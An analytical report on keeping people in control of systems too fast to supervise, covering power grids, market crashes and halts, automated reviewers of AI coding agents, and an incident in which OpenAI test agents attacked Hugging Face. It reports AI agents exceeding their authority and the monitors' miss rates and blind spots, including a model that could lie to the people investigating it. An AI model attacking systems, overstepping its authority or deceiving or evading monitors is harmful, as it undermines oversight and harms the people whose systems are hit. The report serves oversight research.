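The Spanish generators are a harder case. A plant that disconnects early tracks its owner's reason for fitting the protection, which is to save the equipment, but not the grid operator's reason for wanting the plant to stay connected. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition refers to the *relevant* reasons, so somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant when they conflict. Tracing is no easier, because an engineer might have understood each plant's settings without anyone understanding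 what hundreds of plants would do together.

The conditions are also hard to verify. Tracking depends partly on what a system would do in situations that have not arisen, and tests cannot cover all of them. Tracing depends on what a person understands, which a signature on an authorisation form does not prove.

An auditor can partly test whether an organisation has meaningful control. The auditor could show the head of security 20 simulated alarms and ask what the program will do in each. If she predicts only 12 correctly, she does not understand the program well enough to authorise it. To test tracking, the auditor could add a computer to the exempt list and check whether the program's behaviour changes. Such tests can expose a lack of control more easily than they can prove its presence, but an organisation that has never tried them has little basis for claiming to have it.

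### Situations that nobody foresaw

An obvious objection to setting limits in advance is that no one can foresee every situation. Kang and colleagues' program had no information about the file transfer, and the Iberian defence plans did not cover a rapid rise in voltage.

The best reply is that an envelope only has to limit the harm when the machine is wrong, including in situations nobody anticipated. Wrongly isolating one office computer for 15 minutes is a small loss, whether the cause is a faulty sensor, a planned transfer or something nobody has thought of. A person deciding in the moment would not have foreseen the situation either, and would have had less time to think than the people who set the limits.

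This reply works only if the machine has a harmless way to fail, as run-time assurance also requires. Disconnecting was meant to be the safe response for each Spanish power plant, but the disconnections brought down the grid. Preset rules that people carry out have the same problem. Half an hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to damp oscillations in the grid. It succeeded, but *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, notes that it made the high voltage worse. Designers therefore need to ask how each fallback affects everything connected to it, and whether it stays safe if many machines use it at once.

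### Limits that widen under pressure

Limits that start out narrow may widen over time, because each extension saves work and looks modest compared with the last. If a manager raises a limit by 20 per cent every quarter, it more than doubles in a year, even though nobody decided to double it. The US Army's use of Patriot's automatic mode spread in a similar way after the Gulf War.

Ghanem proposes making every extension a formal decision, recorded under the name of the person who made it. That person must be independent of the team that builds or runs the machine, and the machine can never make the decision itself. The pressure to extend the envelope would remain, but someone would be accountable for giving in to it. An organisation could go further and make each extension expire, so that the envelope returns to its original size unless someone justifies the larger one again.

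The justification should be stronger than a clean record, because a short record proves little, as with the flight tests of Auto GCAS. A defender that has isolated 300 computers without a serious mistake could still be making one in every 100 isolations. That error rate might be good enough for office computers but not for a hospital's servers.

However, a rule that slows dangerous extensions of a limit will also slow necessary corrections unless the two follow different procedures. According to UKERC, Spain's grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable generators and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements when the blackout came. It seems sensible to let almost anyone responsible tighten a limit at once but make loosening it slow. But that would not have helped Spain much, because its generators needed a new way of working, not just a tighter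 limit.

### Actions that only look reversible

This scheme depends on being able to undo mistakes, but reversing an action does not always reverse its effects. The defender can reconnect a computer in a second, but that does not make up for an order the employee could not place while offline. An operator can close a circuit breaker again almost as quickly as it opened, but after the Iberian blackout, restoring power took up to 16 hours in some parts of Spain, and several local attempts to restart the grid failed.

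Kang and colleagues reply that an organisation should measure reversibility rather than assume it. They require a rehearsal of every rollback and a time limit for completing it. If the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the program loses its authority to act until it passes a new test. This is a good answer for a computer network, because a rehearsal would reveal, for example, that the saved settings are out of date or that restoring them requires a server that the program has just isolated.

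Rehearsing with one computer still reveals little about how reconnecting 150 would go, and nobody can cause a national blackout just to practise for one. Ghanem concedes that physical systems often cannot undo their actions, and that extending the framework to them would require a separate treatment of consequences. The action envelope is therefore most convincing for small, brief actions in software. For missiles and power grids, people still have to set limits in advance because there is no time to do anything else, but they cannot count on being able to undo a mistake.

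## Can the process be slowed to a speed people can follow?

The speed of a stock market depends largely on rules that people write, whereas nobody can slow an incoming missile or a rising voltage. Exchanges can refuse orders, delay them or halt trading, and they keep detailed records of what follows. This makes financial markets the best-documented case of people changing the pace of a process instead of trying to keep up with it.

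### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff at the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

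| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers had bought some of these contracts, sell about 2,000; the price falls 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
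| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back to normal prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an invented example, 30,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 2,700 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although nobody new wants to buy. Something similar happened that afternoon. Volume soared while buyers disappeared, and by 2:45 the waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level.

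People chose the pace of the May 2010 sale, which took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same fund entered some orders by hand and used algorithms that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

Not everyone blames the fund. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports the view of Nanex, a market-data company, that the program merely waited for buyers to accept its price and did most of its selling after the market had hit bottom. The official figures support the claim about timing, since the program had sold only 35,000 contracts by 2:45. But those sales were more than two-fifths of the net selling by long-term investors up to then, so they probably made some difference.

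### What the five-second pause did

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, had software to guard against a cascade of stop-loss orders. Stop-loss orders are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, but the exchange did not carry any out. The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure eased during the pause and buying interest grew.

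The five-second pause more likely helped by letting buy orders accumulate, many of them from computers, before any more sales went through than by giving people time to think. Few traders could have worked out in five seconds why the market was collapsing, and a trained pilot has about that long just to respond to a TCAS advisory. We can't know what would have happened without the pause, but the recovery followed so closely that coincidence seems a poor explanation.

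Pauses worked less well in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop after a large price movement so that staff could assess the situation. The staff had to consider whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel some of the day's trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

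Each firm had a good reason to stop, but trading continued without them. With no serious buyers, sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only because they must always quote a price. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The New York Stock Exchange had a similar problem, because a pause can fail if it slows only some of the participants. The exchange switched a share to a slower, manual auction when the price moved too far, but other exchanges did not have to follow. CME Group describes how three large companies' shares kept falling as orders went to other venues. One of them, Accenture, fell to one cent, more than two minutes after the E-mini had resumed trading. CME had an interest in faulting other exchanges' rules, but the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also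 said that differing rules had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, began sending unintended orders. Staff had far more than five seconds to respond, but they took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then the software had made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

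The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, explains the fault. A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, without retesting Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

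Knight's staff missed or misread several chances to intervene:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitor did not display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged behind when volume was high.
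- Technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, the firm had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short (sold without owning them). If these positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders then. At the same rate, even a person who noticed the problem and disconnected the system within ten seconds would have let through about $25 million.

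Knight's staff had time to disconnect the system, and most of the damage came after they could reasonably have reacted. But they had no instruction to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect.

### Price spikes too brief for people

Many market disturbances end before anyone could disconnect anything. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day. They published a later version as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

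Very short events were far more common than longer ones, and the pattern of event sizes changed below about a second, roughly the time a person needs to notice something and act. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase". They explain it with a model in which each trader looks at the last *m* price movements, up or down, and follows one of about 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> distinct strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so if 100 programs share them, an average of about six use each strategy and tend to buy or sell together. With *m* = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, and programs seldom use the same one.

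The model fits the pattern but does not show who was trading. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these events, from four especially volatile months, and traced 68 per cent to intermarket sweep orders, which US rules allow. An exchange that receives a sweep order trades at once without checking for better prices elsewhere. The sender must also send orders to other exchanges to match the best prices they display, but may ignore the next-best offers there. A large order can therefore use up all the reasonable offers on one exchange while other exchanges still have some. In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and recovered at once. Of the 58 trades involved, 57 were marked as sweep orders.

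Johnson and colleagues argued that market rules were not to blame, because upward spikes were about as common as crashes, and a rule such as a restriction on short selling should affect prices in only one direction. This symmetry is not evidence against sweep orders as a cause, because they can be orders to buy or to sell.

A later analysis, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), gives more weight to the supply of offers than to either explanation. It used nearly the same definition on 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events came on a single day in January, when short sellers rushed to buy shares back, so the increase is less dramatic than it looks. The gap between the best prices to buy and to sell tended to widen before an event began, and the largest jumps occurred when there was little trading. Henrichs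 and colleagues infer that cancelled orders leave holes in the list of offers, so the next sizeable order moves the price a long way. People can cause this as well as computers can, although the researchers would need complete order records to confirm it.

These explanations can all be partly right, since a sweep order may hit a thin market and set off similar programs. The counts show that prices often move too fast for anyone to intervene, but not that machines trading with one another cause most of these movements or that the movements do lasting harm.

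### Remedies that give people time

Halts and price bands apply across the whole market. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), that required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Orders could no longer escape to other venues, as they had in May. Price bands have since replaced that rule. If a large company's share has averaged $100 over the last five minutes, a 5 per cent band forbids trades below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share halts everywhere for five minutes. The band prevents a sale at one cent without anyone having to notice it, and the halt gives people time to find out what is wrong.

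Pre-trade limits apply to a single firm. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The rule already applied to Knight, which the SEC fined $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Such limits set bounds in advance, but they also let staff investigate for as long as they need once the orders have been stopped.

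A kill function cancels a firm's waiting orders and prevents new ones. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. If a person has to trigger it, it can't work until that person understands what is happening, which would have taken a long time at Knight. The firm is also left with whatever it has already bought.

### Remedies that only remove the reward for speed

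The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through a coil of optical fibre about 38 miles long. Some orders on IEX are "pegged", meaning that the exchange adjusts their price to follow the best prices elsewhere. The delay gives IEX time to adjust a pegged order before a fast trader who has seen a price change on another exchange can buy at the old price. This works only because IEX does not delay its own adjustments. If it delayed everything equally, messages would still arrive in the same order, and the fastest trader could still buy at the old price.

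Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a more thorough change, called frequent batch auctions. Exchanges now process orders one at a time as they arrive. Under the proposal, they would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them at a single price.

Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when public news raises their value to $10.09. The dealer needs 100 microseconds to withdraw the offer, and a rival needs 99 to accept it. In continuous trading the rival gets there first and gains $90, although both saw the news at the same moment. This happens every time there is such news, so both have a financial incentive to keep buying faster equipment. The dealer will also charge all customers a little more to cover the losses.

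With a batch auction every tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, the dealer can nearly always withdraw before the interval ends. Arriving a microsecond earlier helps the rival only if the news comes so late that there is time for the rival's message but not the dealer's, which is true for one microsecond in every 100,000. The rival's average gain therefore drops from $90 to less than a tenth of a cent. Even in that rare case, if two rivals both want all the shares, they have to outbid each other, so the price rises towards $10.09 and the dealer receives most of the difference.

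These designs do not let people follow the market. A tenth of a second is slightly shorter than the fastest key press in the Model Human Processor, and 350 microseconds is hundreds of times shorter than a typical one.

| Remedy | Length of delay | Do people get time to think? | Effect on the reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in one share | 5 minutes | Yes | None once trading resumes |
| CME's pause in 2010 | 5 seconds | Very little | None once trading resumes |
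| Pre-trade limit or kill function | Until the firm restarts | Yes, at that firm | None |
| Batch auction | 0.1 seconds | No | Removes almost all of it |
| IEX's delay | 0.00035 seconds | No | Reduces it for pegged orders |

### Do halts and delays work?

The five-second pause of 2010 is the most encouraging evidence for halts, but traders did not expect it. When they can see a halt coming, they may hurry to trade before it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the reasoning in 1994. Someone who fears being unable to sell for the next hour has a reason to sell now, and if enough people do, the price reaches the threshold sooner than it would have without the rule. Economists call this the magnet effect.

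A trading halt in China's stock market seems to have encouraged selling in January 2016. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. On 7 January the index fell 5 per cent soon after the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in about a minute. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, in its first week. Investors were already alarmed, so the halt was not the only cause, but the two thresholds were so close together that the pause served largely as a warning to sell before trading stopped for the day. A halt probably calms people better if they expect to be able to trade afterwards.

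There is good evidence of the problem batch auctions are meant to solve, but much less evidence that they would solve it. Budish and colleagues found in millisecond data that competition had raised the speed a trader needed to profit from opportunities like the $90 gain, without making those opportunities smaller or rarer. Budish, Cramton and Shim add in their letter to the futures regulator that batching should leave more offers in the market, making it less prone to miniature crashes. This is plausible if thin markets cause the spikes, as Henrichs and colleagues believe. But batching alone would not have prevented the Flash Crash, because a program that sells for 20 minutes regardless of price can also push the market down through a long series of auctions.

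Central banks have begun to ask what happens when traders use AI agents that learn their own strategies. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in February 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies and feed bubbles and crashes. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Neither was describing something that had already happened. An advantage of halts and pre-trade limits is that they can be applied without knowing how an agent reaches its decisions. But an agent that learns from past prices might also learn to sell just before prices reach the threshold for a halt, which would strengthen the magnet effect.

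### When slowing is possible

Slowing worked in the E-mini because one exchange ran the whole market and could stop everyone at once. It also helped that waiting did little damage, since a share is usually worth much the same after a five-minute halt and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening. An F-16 keeps falling while its pilot thinks, so nobody can pause the process for a pilot who is 1.5 seconds from the last point of recovery.

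A company that runs AI agents meets the first condition because it controls its own software. The company with 50 agents, for example, could slow them from 1,000 actions an hour to the 30 that one reviewer can check. But it would lose 97 per cent of their output, and a competitor that did not wait for review would finish sooner.

Waiting may be much more dangerous between armed rivals. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, uses the Flash Crash as a warning in his book *Army of None* (2018). He fears a "flash war", in which two countries' autonomous weapons respond to each other faster than their leaders can follow, and a false alarm or a small clash grows into a battle that neither side chose. This would resemble what happened in the E-mini, where the fund's program reacted to trading that its own sales had helped to stir up. But no authority could pause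 both countries as an exchange can pause trading, and a missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards as trades can.

The analogy behind Scharre's argument has limits. Ships and missiles take minutes or hours to move, which gives leaders some chance to step in, but attacks on computer networks might not give them that chance. Countries could also agree in advance to hold certain weapons back until a person approves their use. Each country would have to trust that the others' software waits for approval, because changing a few lines of code could remove that step without anyone outside noticing.

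## Can software supervise software that people cannot keep up with?

A company that does not want to slow its AI agents down can have a second program check their actions, which lets most through, blocks some and refers a few to a person. Run-time assurance divides the work in a similar way, but its monitor checks something engineers can measure, such as a robot's distance from the edge of a platform. The program that reviews an AI agent is usually an AI model too, and must judge something much vaguer, such as whether the user would have agreed to an action.

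### From permission prompts to an automated reviewer

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved nearly every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would use an automated reviewer instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens to each action:

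1. **Fixed rules.** Actions that only read or search go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those later.
2. **A quick check.** For anything else, an AI model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
3. **A slower check.** If the quick check flags the action, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
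4. **A refusal.** The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Suppose a user types "cancel my job". The agent finds several jobs running, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

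The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. But without them, the reviewer sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

Checking one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up. An agent chasing an unpaid invoice might send the customer a polite reminder every hour, and each message would look fine on its own. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI built it after a model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused internal use of the model and restored limited access once the new safeguards were ready. If the model appears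 to be crossing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. If the user is asleep, the work is delayed, but the suspected action does not continue.

OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more unwanted actions. It judged all the unwanted actions they missed to be of low severity, but did not report miss or false-alarm rates.

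### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic did publish rates for its reviewer:

| Test | Error | After the quick check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

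The slower check removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic accepts that the automated reviewer is arguably worse than a person who checks every action carefully. To find out how carefully people check, the company hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or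 more requests. The reviewer did equally well throughout.

This is good evidence that software does not tire as people do. The comparison is probably too harsh on people, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even real users three times as careful as the testers would stop only about 41 per cent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

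Results from everyday use also favour the automated reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is weaker because people who choose different settings may also do different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

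The miss rate depends heavily on the test. On artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved the reviewer. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of a stress test with 253 actions, gives a much higher figure. The system let through 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20 per cent of the legitimate ones. Some of these misses occurred because the fixed rules let actions through before the AI model saw them. Among the actions that were supposed to reach the model, the miss rate was still 70 per cent. The test was small and artificial, so 81 per cent is a poor estimate for ordinary work, but the result suggests that the reviewer can do far worse than Anthropic's own tests indicate.

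### A million actions a day

Even an accurate reviewer can create more work than people can handle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents take a million actions a day and that ten of them are harmful. The reviewer catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions, wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, and refers everything it flags to a person:

harmful actions referred: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

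harmless actions referred: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

total: about 1,010 referrals a day

time needed: 1,010 × 5 minutes ≈ 84 hours a day.

Checking every action by hand would take more than 83,000 hours, so the reviewer has removed about 99.9 per cent of the work, but the company still needs 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Each of them reads about 92 referrals a day, of which, on average, fewer than one is a harmful action. Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands in much the same conditions. If the staff recognise only half of the harmful actions referred to them, the company stops fewer than five of the ten.

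| Change to the example | Referrals a day | Harmful actions among them | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,010 | 9.5 | 84 |
| 0.4 per cent false alarms, the rate Anthropic measured | 4,010 | 9.5 | 334 |
| 0.01 per cent false alarms | 110 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 per cent false alarms, but only 80 per cent of harmful actions caught | 108 | 8 | 9 |
| People read a random tenth of the referrals | 101 | About 1 | 8 |

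Reducing false alarms helps most. A tenfold reduction leaves little more than a day's work for one person. But as in Anthropic's results, the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to accept more misses. In the fourth row, this lets an extra one or two harmful actions through each day.

Sampling saves just as much time, but the company must decide whether to allow the 900 or so referrals that nobody reads. Allowing them would let through eight or nine harmful actions, while keeping them blocked would stop about 900 legitimate ones. A sample is therefore more useful for measuring how well the reviewer works than for deciding individual cases.

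Anthropic avoids referring most blocked actions to a person by returning them to the agent. If each action had an independent 0.4 per cent chance of a false alarm, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million attempts. Real false alarms probably cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the task may try a similar action again. The agent still works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. But no person sees most of the blocks as they happen, including the correct ones that might show that an agent has started to go wrong.

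### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI had not intended this and did not know it was happening. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

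| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
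| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Reviewing the 17,600 actions at five minutes each would have taken one person nearly 1,500 hours, and reading the messages at ten seconds each would have taken almost 200 more. Only software could have watched every action as it happened.

A person could have stopped the agents by shutting down the tests at any time in the twelve days between the start of the attack and the discovery of its source. OpenAI began stopping them the same day the alert came. The delay arose because the monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

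OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of its teams noticed some of the unwanted behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI concludes that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". That is reasonable for detection, but a faster monitor would not have helped with the May warning, because people already had it and did not pass it on to those who needed it.

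### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may fail to notice a mistake for the same reason that the agent made it. Ghanem expresses this with a formula adapted from research on software reliability:

chance that a mistake gets through = average chance of a mistake × average chance of missing one + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the agent and the reviewer tend to struggle with the same tasks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard:

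| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| A similar reviewer misses it | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| A different kind of reviewer misses it | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The agent makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 tasks. The reviewer similar to the agent misses 230 of them, because most are on tasks that are hard for that reviewer. The other reviewer has the same average miss rate, 30%, but misses only 70. Multiplying the averages would give an estimate of 150 for either reviewer.

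Ghanem cites evidence that AI models make more similar errors as they improve, and that they favour their own answers when judging. Buying the reviewing model from another company may not solve the problem, since both companies may have trained their models on much the same public text. Ghanem also claims that models which build, defend and test software will fail together, but this is still a hypothesis.

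One remedy is to add checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment of what looks normal. For example, an ordinary program can test whether a command would affect a company's live database. However, it can't determine whether the user wanted the change, so it catches only some mistakes.

People are not fully independent reviewers either. Ghanem describes an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. There is a similar pattern in Anthropic's figures, where the reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers should have caught about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, but they caught six. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. Routine approval by a person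 therefore adds very little, though a more attentive person would add more.

### Who checks the checker?

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to avoid relying on AI. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although it was one of the models involved in the hacking. They found it unreliable for this kind of work, but considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have caught a lie. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expected that to change with later models.

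A third model could check the second, but then somebody would have to check the third. People can instead check a manageable sample of the work themselves. If a model flags 700 agents as having joined an attack and cites a supporting passage for each, a person can compare 50 of those passages with the original records to check for invented evidence. This would miss any agents the model had left out, so the person would also need to read some of the records it had classified as harmless.

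People can also test the reviewer on cases whose answers they already know. This measures ordinary mistakes well, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because a model that recognised the test might behave differently.

### Losing touch with the work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who leave nearly all of a job to software get out of practice. The person who receives a referral may therefore be poorly prepared to judge it.

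Asking people to approve more actions would not help much, since Anthropic's testers got worse at it with every few dozen requests. It might be better to ask them less often and about something larger, such as a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission. Some of those users are no doubt changing their minds about what they want, but they do seem to read the plans. A company could also have its staff do some of the work themselves, as airlines have pilots fly by hand, though it would lose some of the time it had saved.

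### What people still have to do

Somebody has to choose the threshold at which the reviewer blocks an action. If the reviewer can estimate the probability *p* that an action is harmful, blocking is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of the harm > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unnecessary block.

Suppose that an unnecessary block costs $1 in lost time. If the action could destroy a database worth $10,000, the reviewer should block it whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. If the worst result is the loss of a temporary file worth $5, the threshold is one in six. With a single threshold for both, the reviewer would either interrupt the agent constantly or leave the database exposed. The software can estimate the probability, but people have to decide how much each kind of harm matters. They may also decide that some actions are too serious to leave to the reviewer. Anthropic, for example,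 still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auditors have to check the actions that the reviewer allowed as well as those it blocked. In the example with a million actions, one harmful action gets through every two days. An auditor who read 1,000 allowed actions a day, chosen at random, would expect to find one of them about every 2,000 days. Auditors can work much more efficiently by looking at actions that fell just short of the threshold and by planting harmless test cases. If the reviewer misses ten of 100 planted cases, the company learns within a day that the reviewer's miss rate is probably closer to 10 per cent than to the 5 per cent it had assumed. Ghanem suggests comparing that rate with how often the reviewer misses the agent's own mistakes. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the similar reviewer misses 30 per cent of planted mistakes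 but 46 per cent of the agent's, and this ratio of about 1.5 is a sign of shared blind spots.

When the reviewer catches something serious, blocking that one action may leave the cause in place. People still have to find out whether the agent misunderstood an instruction, had access it didn't need or learned a bad habit in training, and whether other copies are doing the same. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use.

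Finally, people must be able to stop the whole system. Ghanem treats this as a human task because a fault may have affected every automatic check inside the system, so that none would trigger a halt. The decision can be useful even if it is slow. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked.

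## What do rules on human oversight demand of systems too fast to supervise?

From December 2027, an electricity company in the European Union that uses AI to disconnect failing power lines will have to make sure that people can oversee the system. The system may act within a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to approve a disconnection beforehand. The company's exact duties depend on the law's wording. A law that required approval would in effect ban the system, while one that only required the company to name an overseer would achieve very little.

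### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of them, including software that filters job applications and safety components in the electricity supply. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The duty of human oversight is in Article 14. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

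1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

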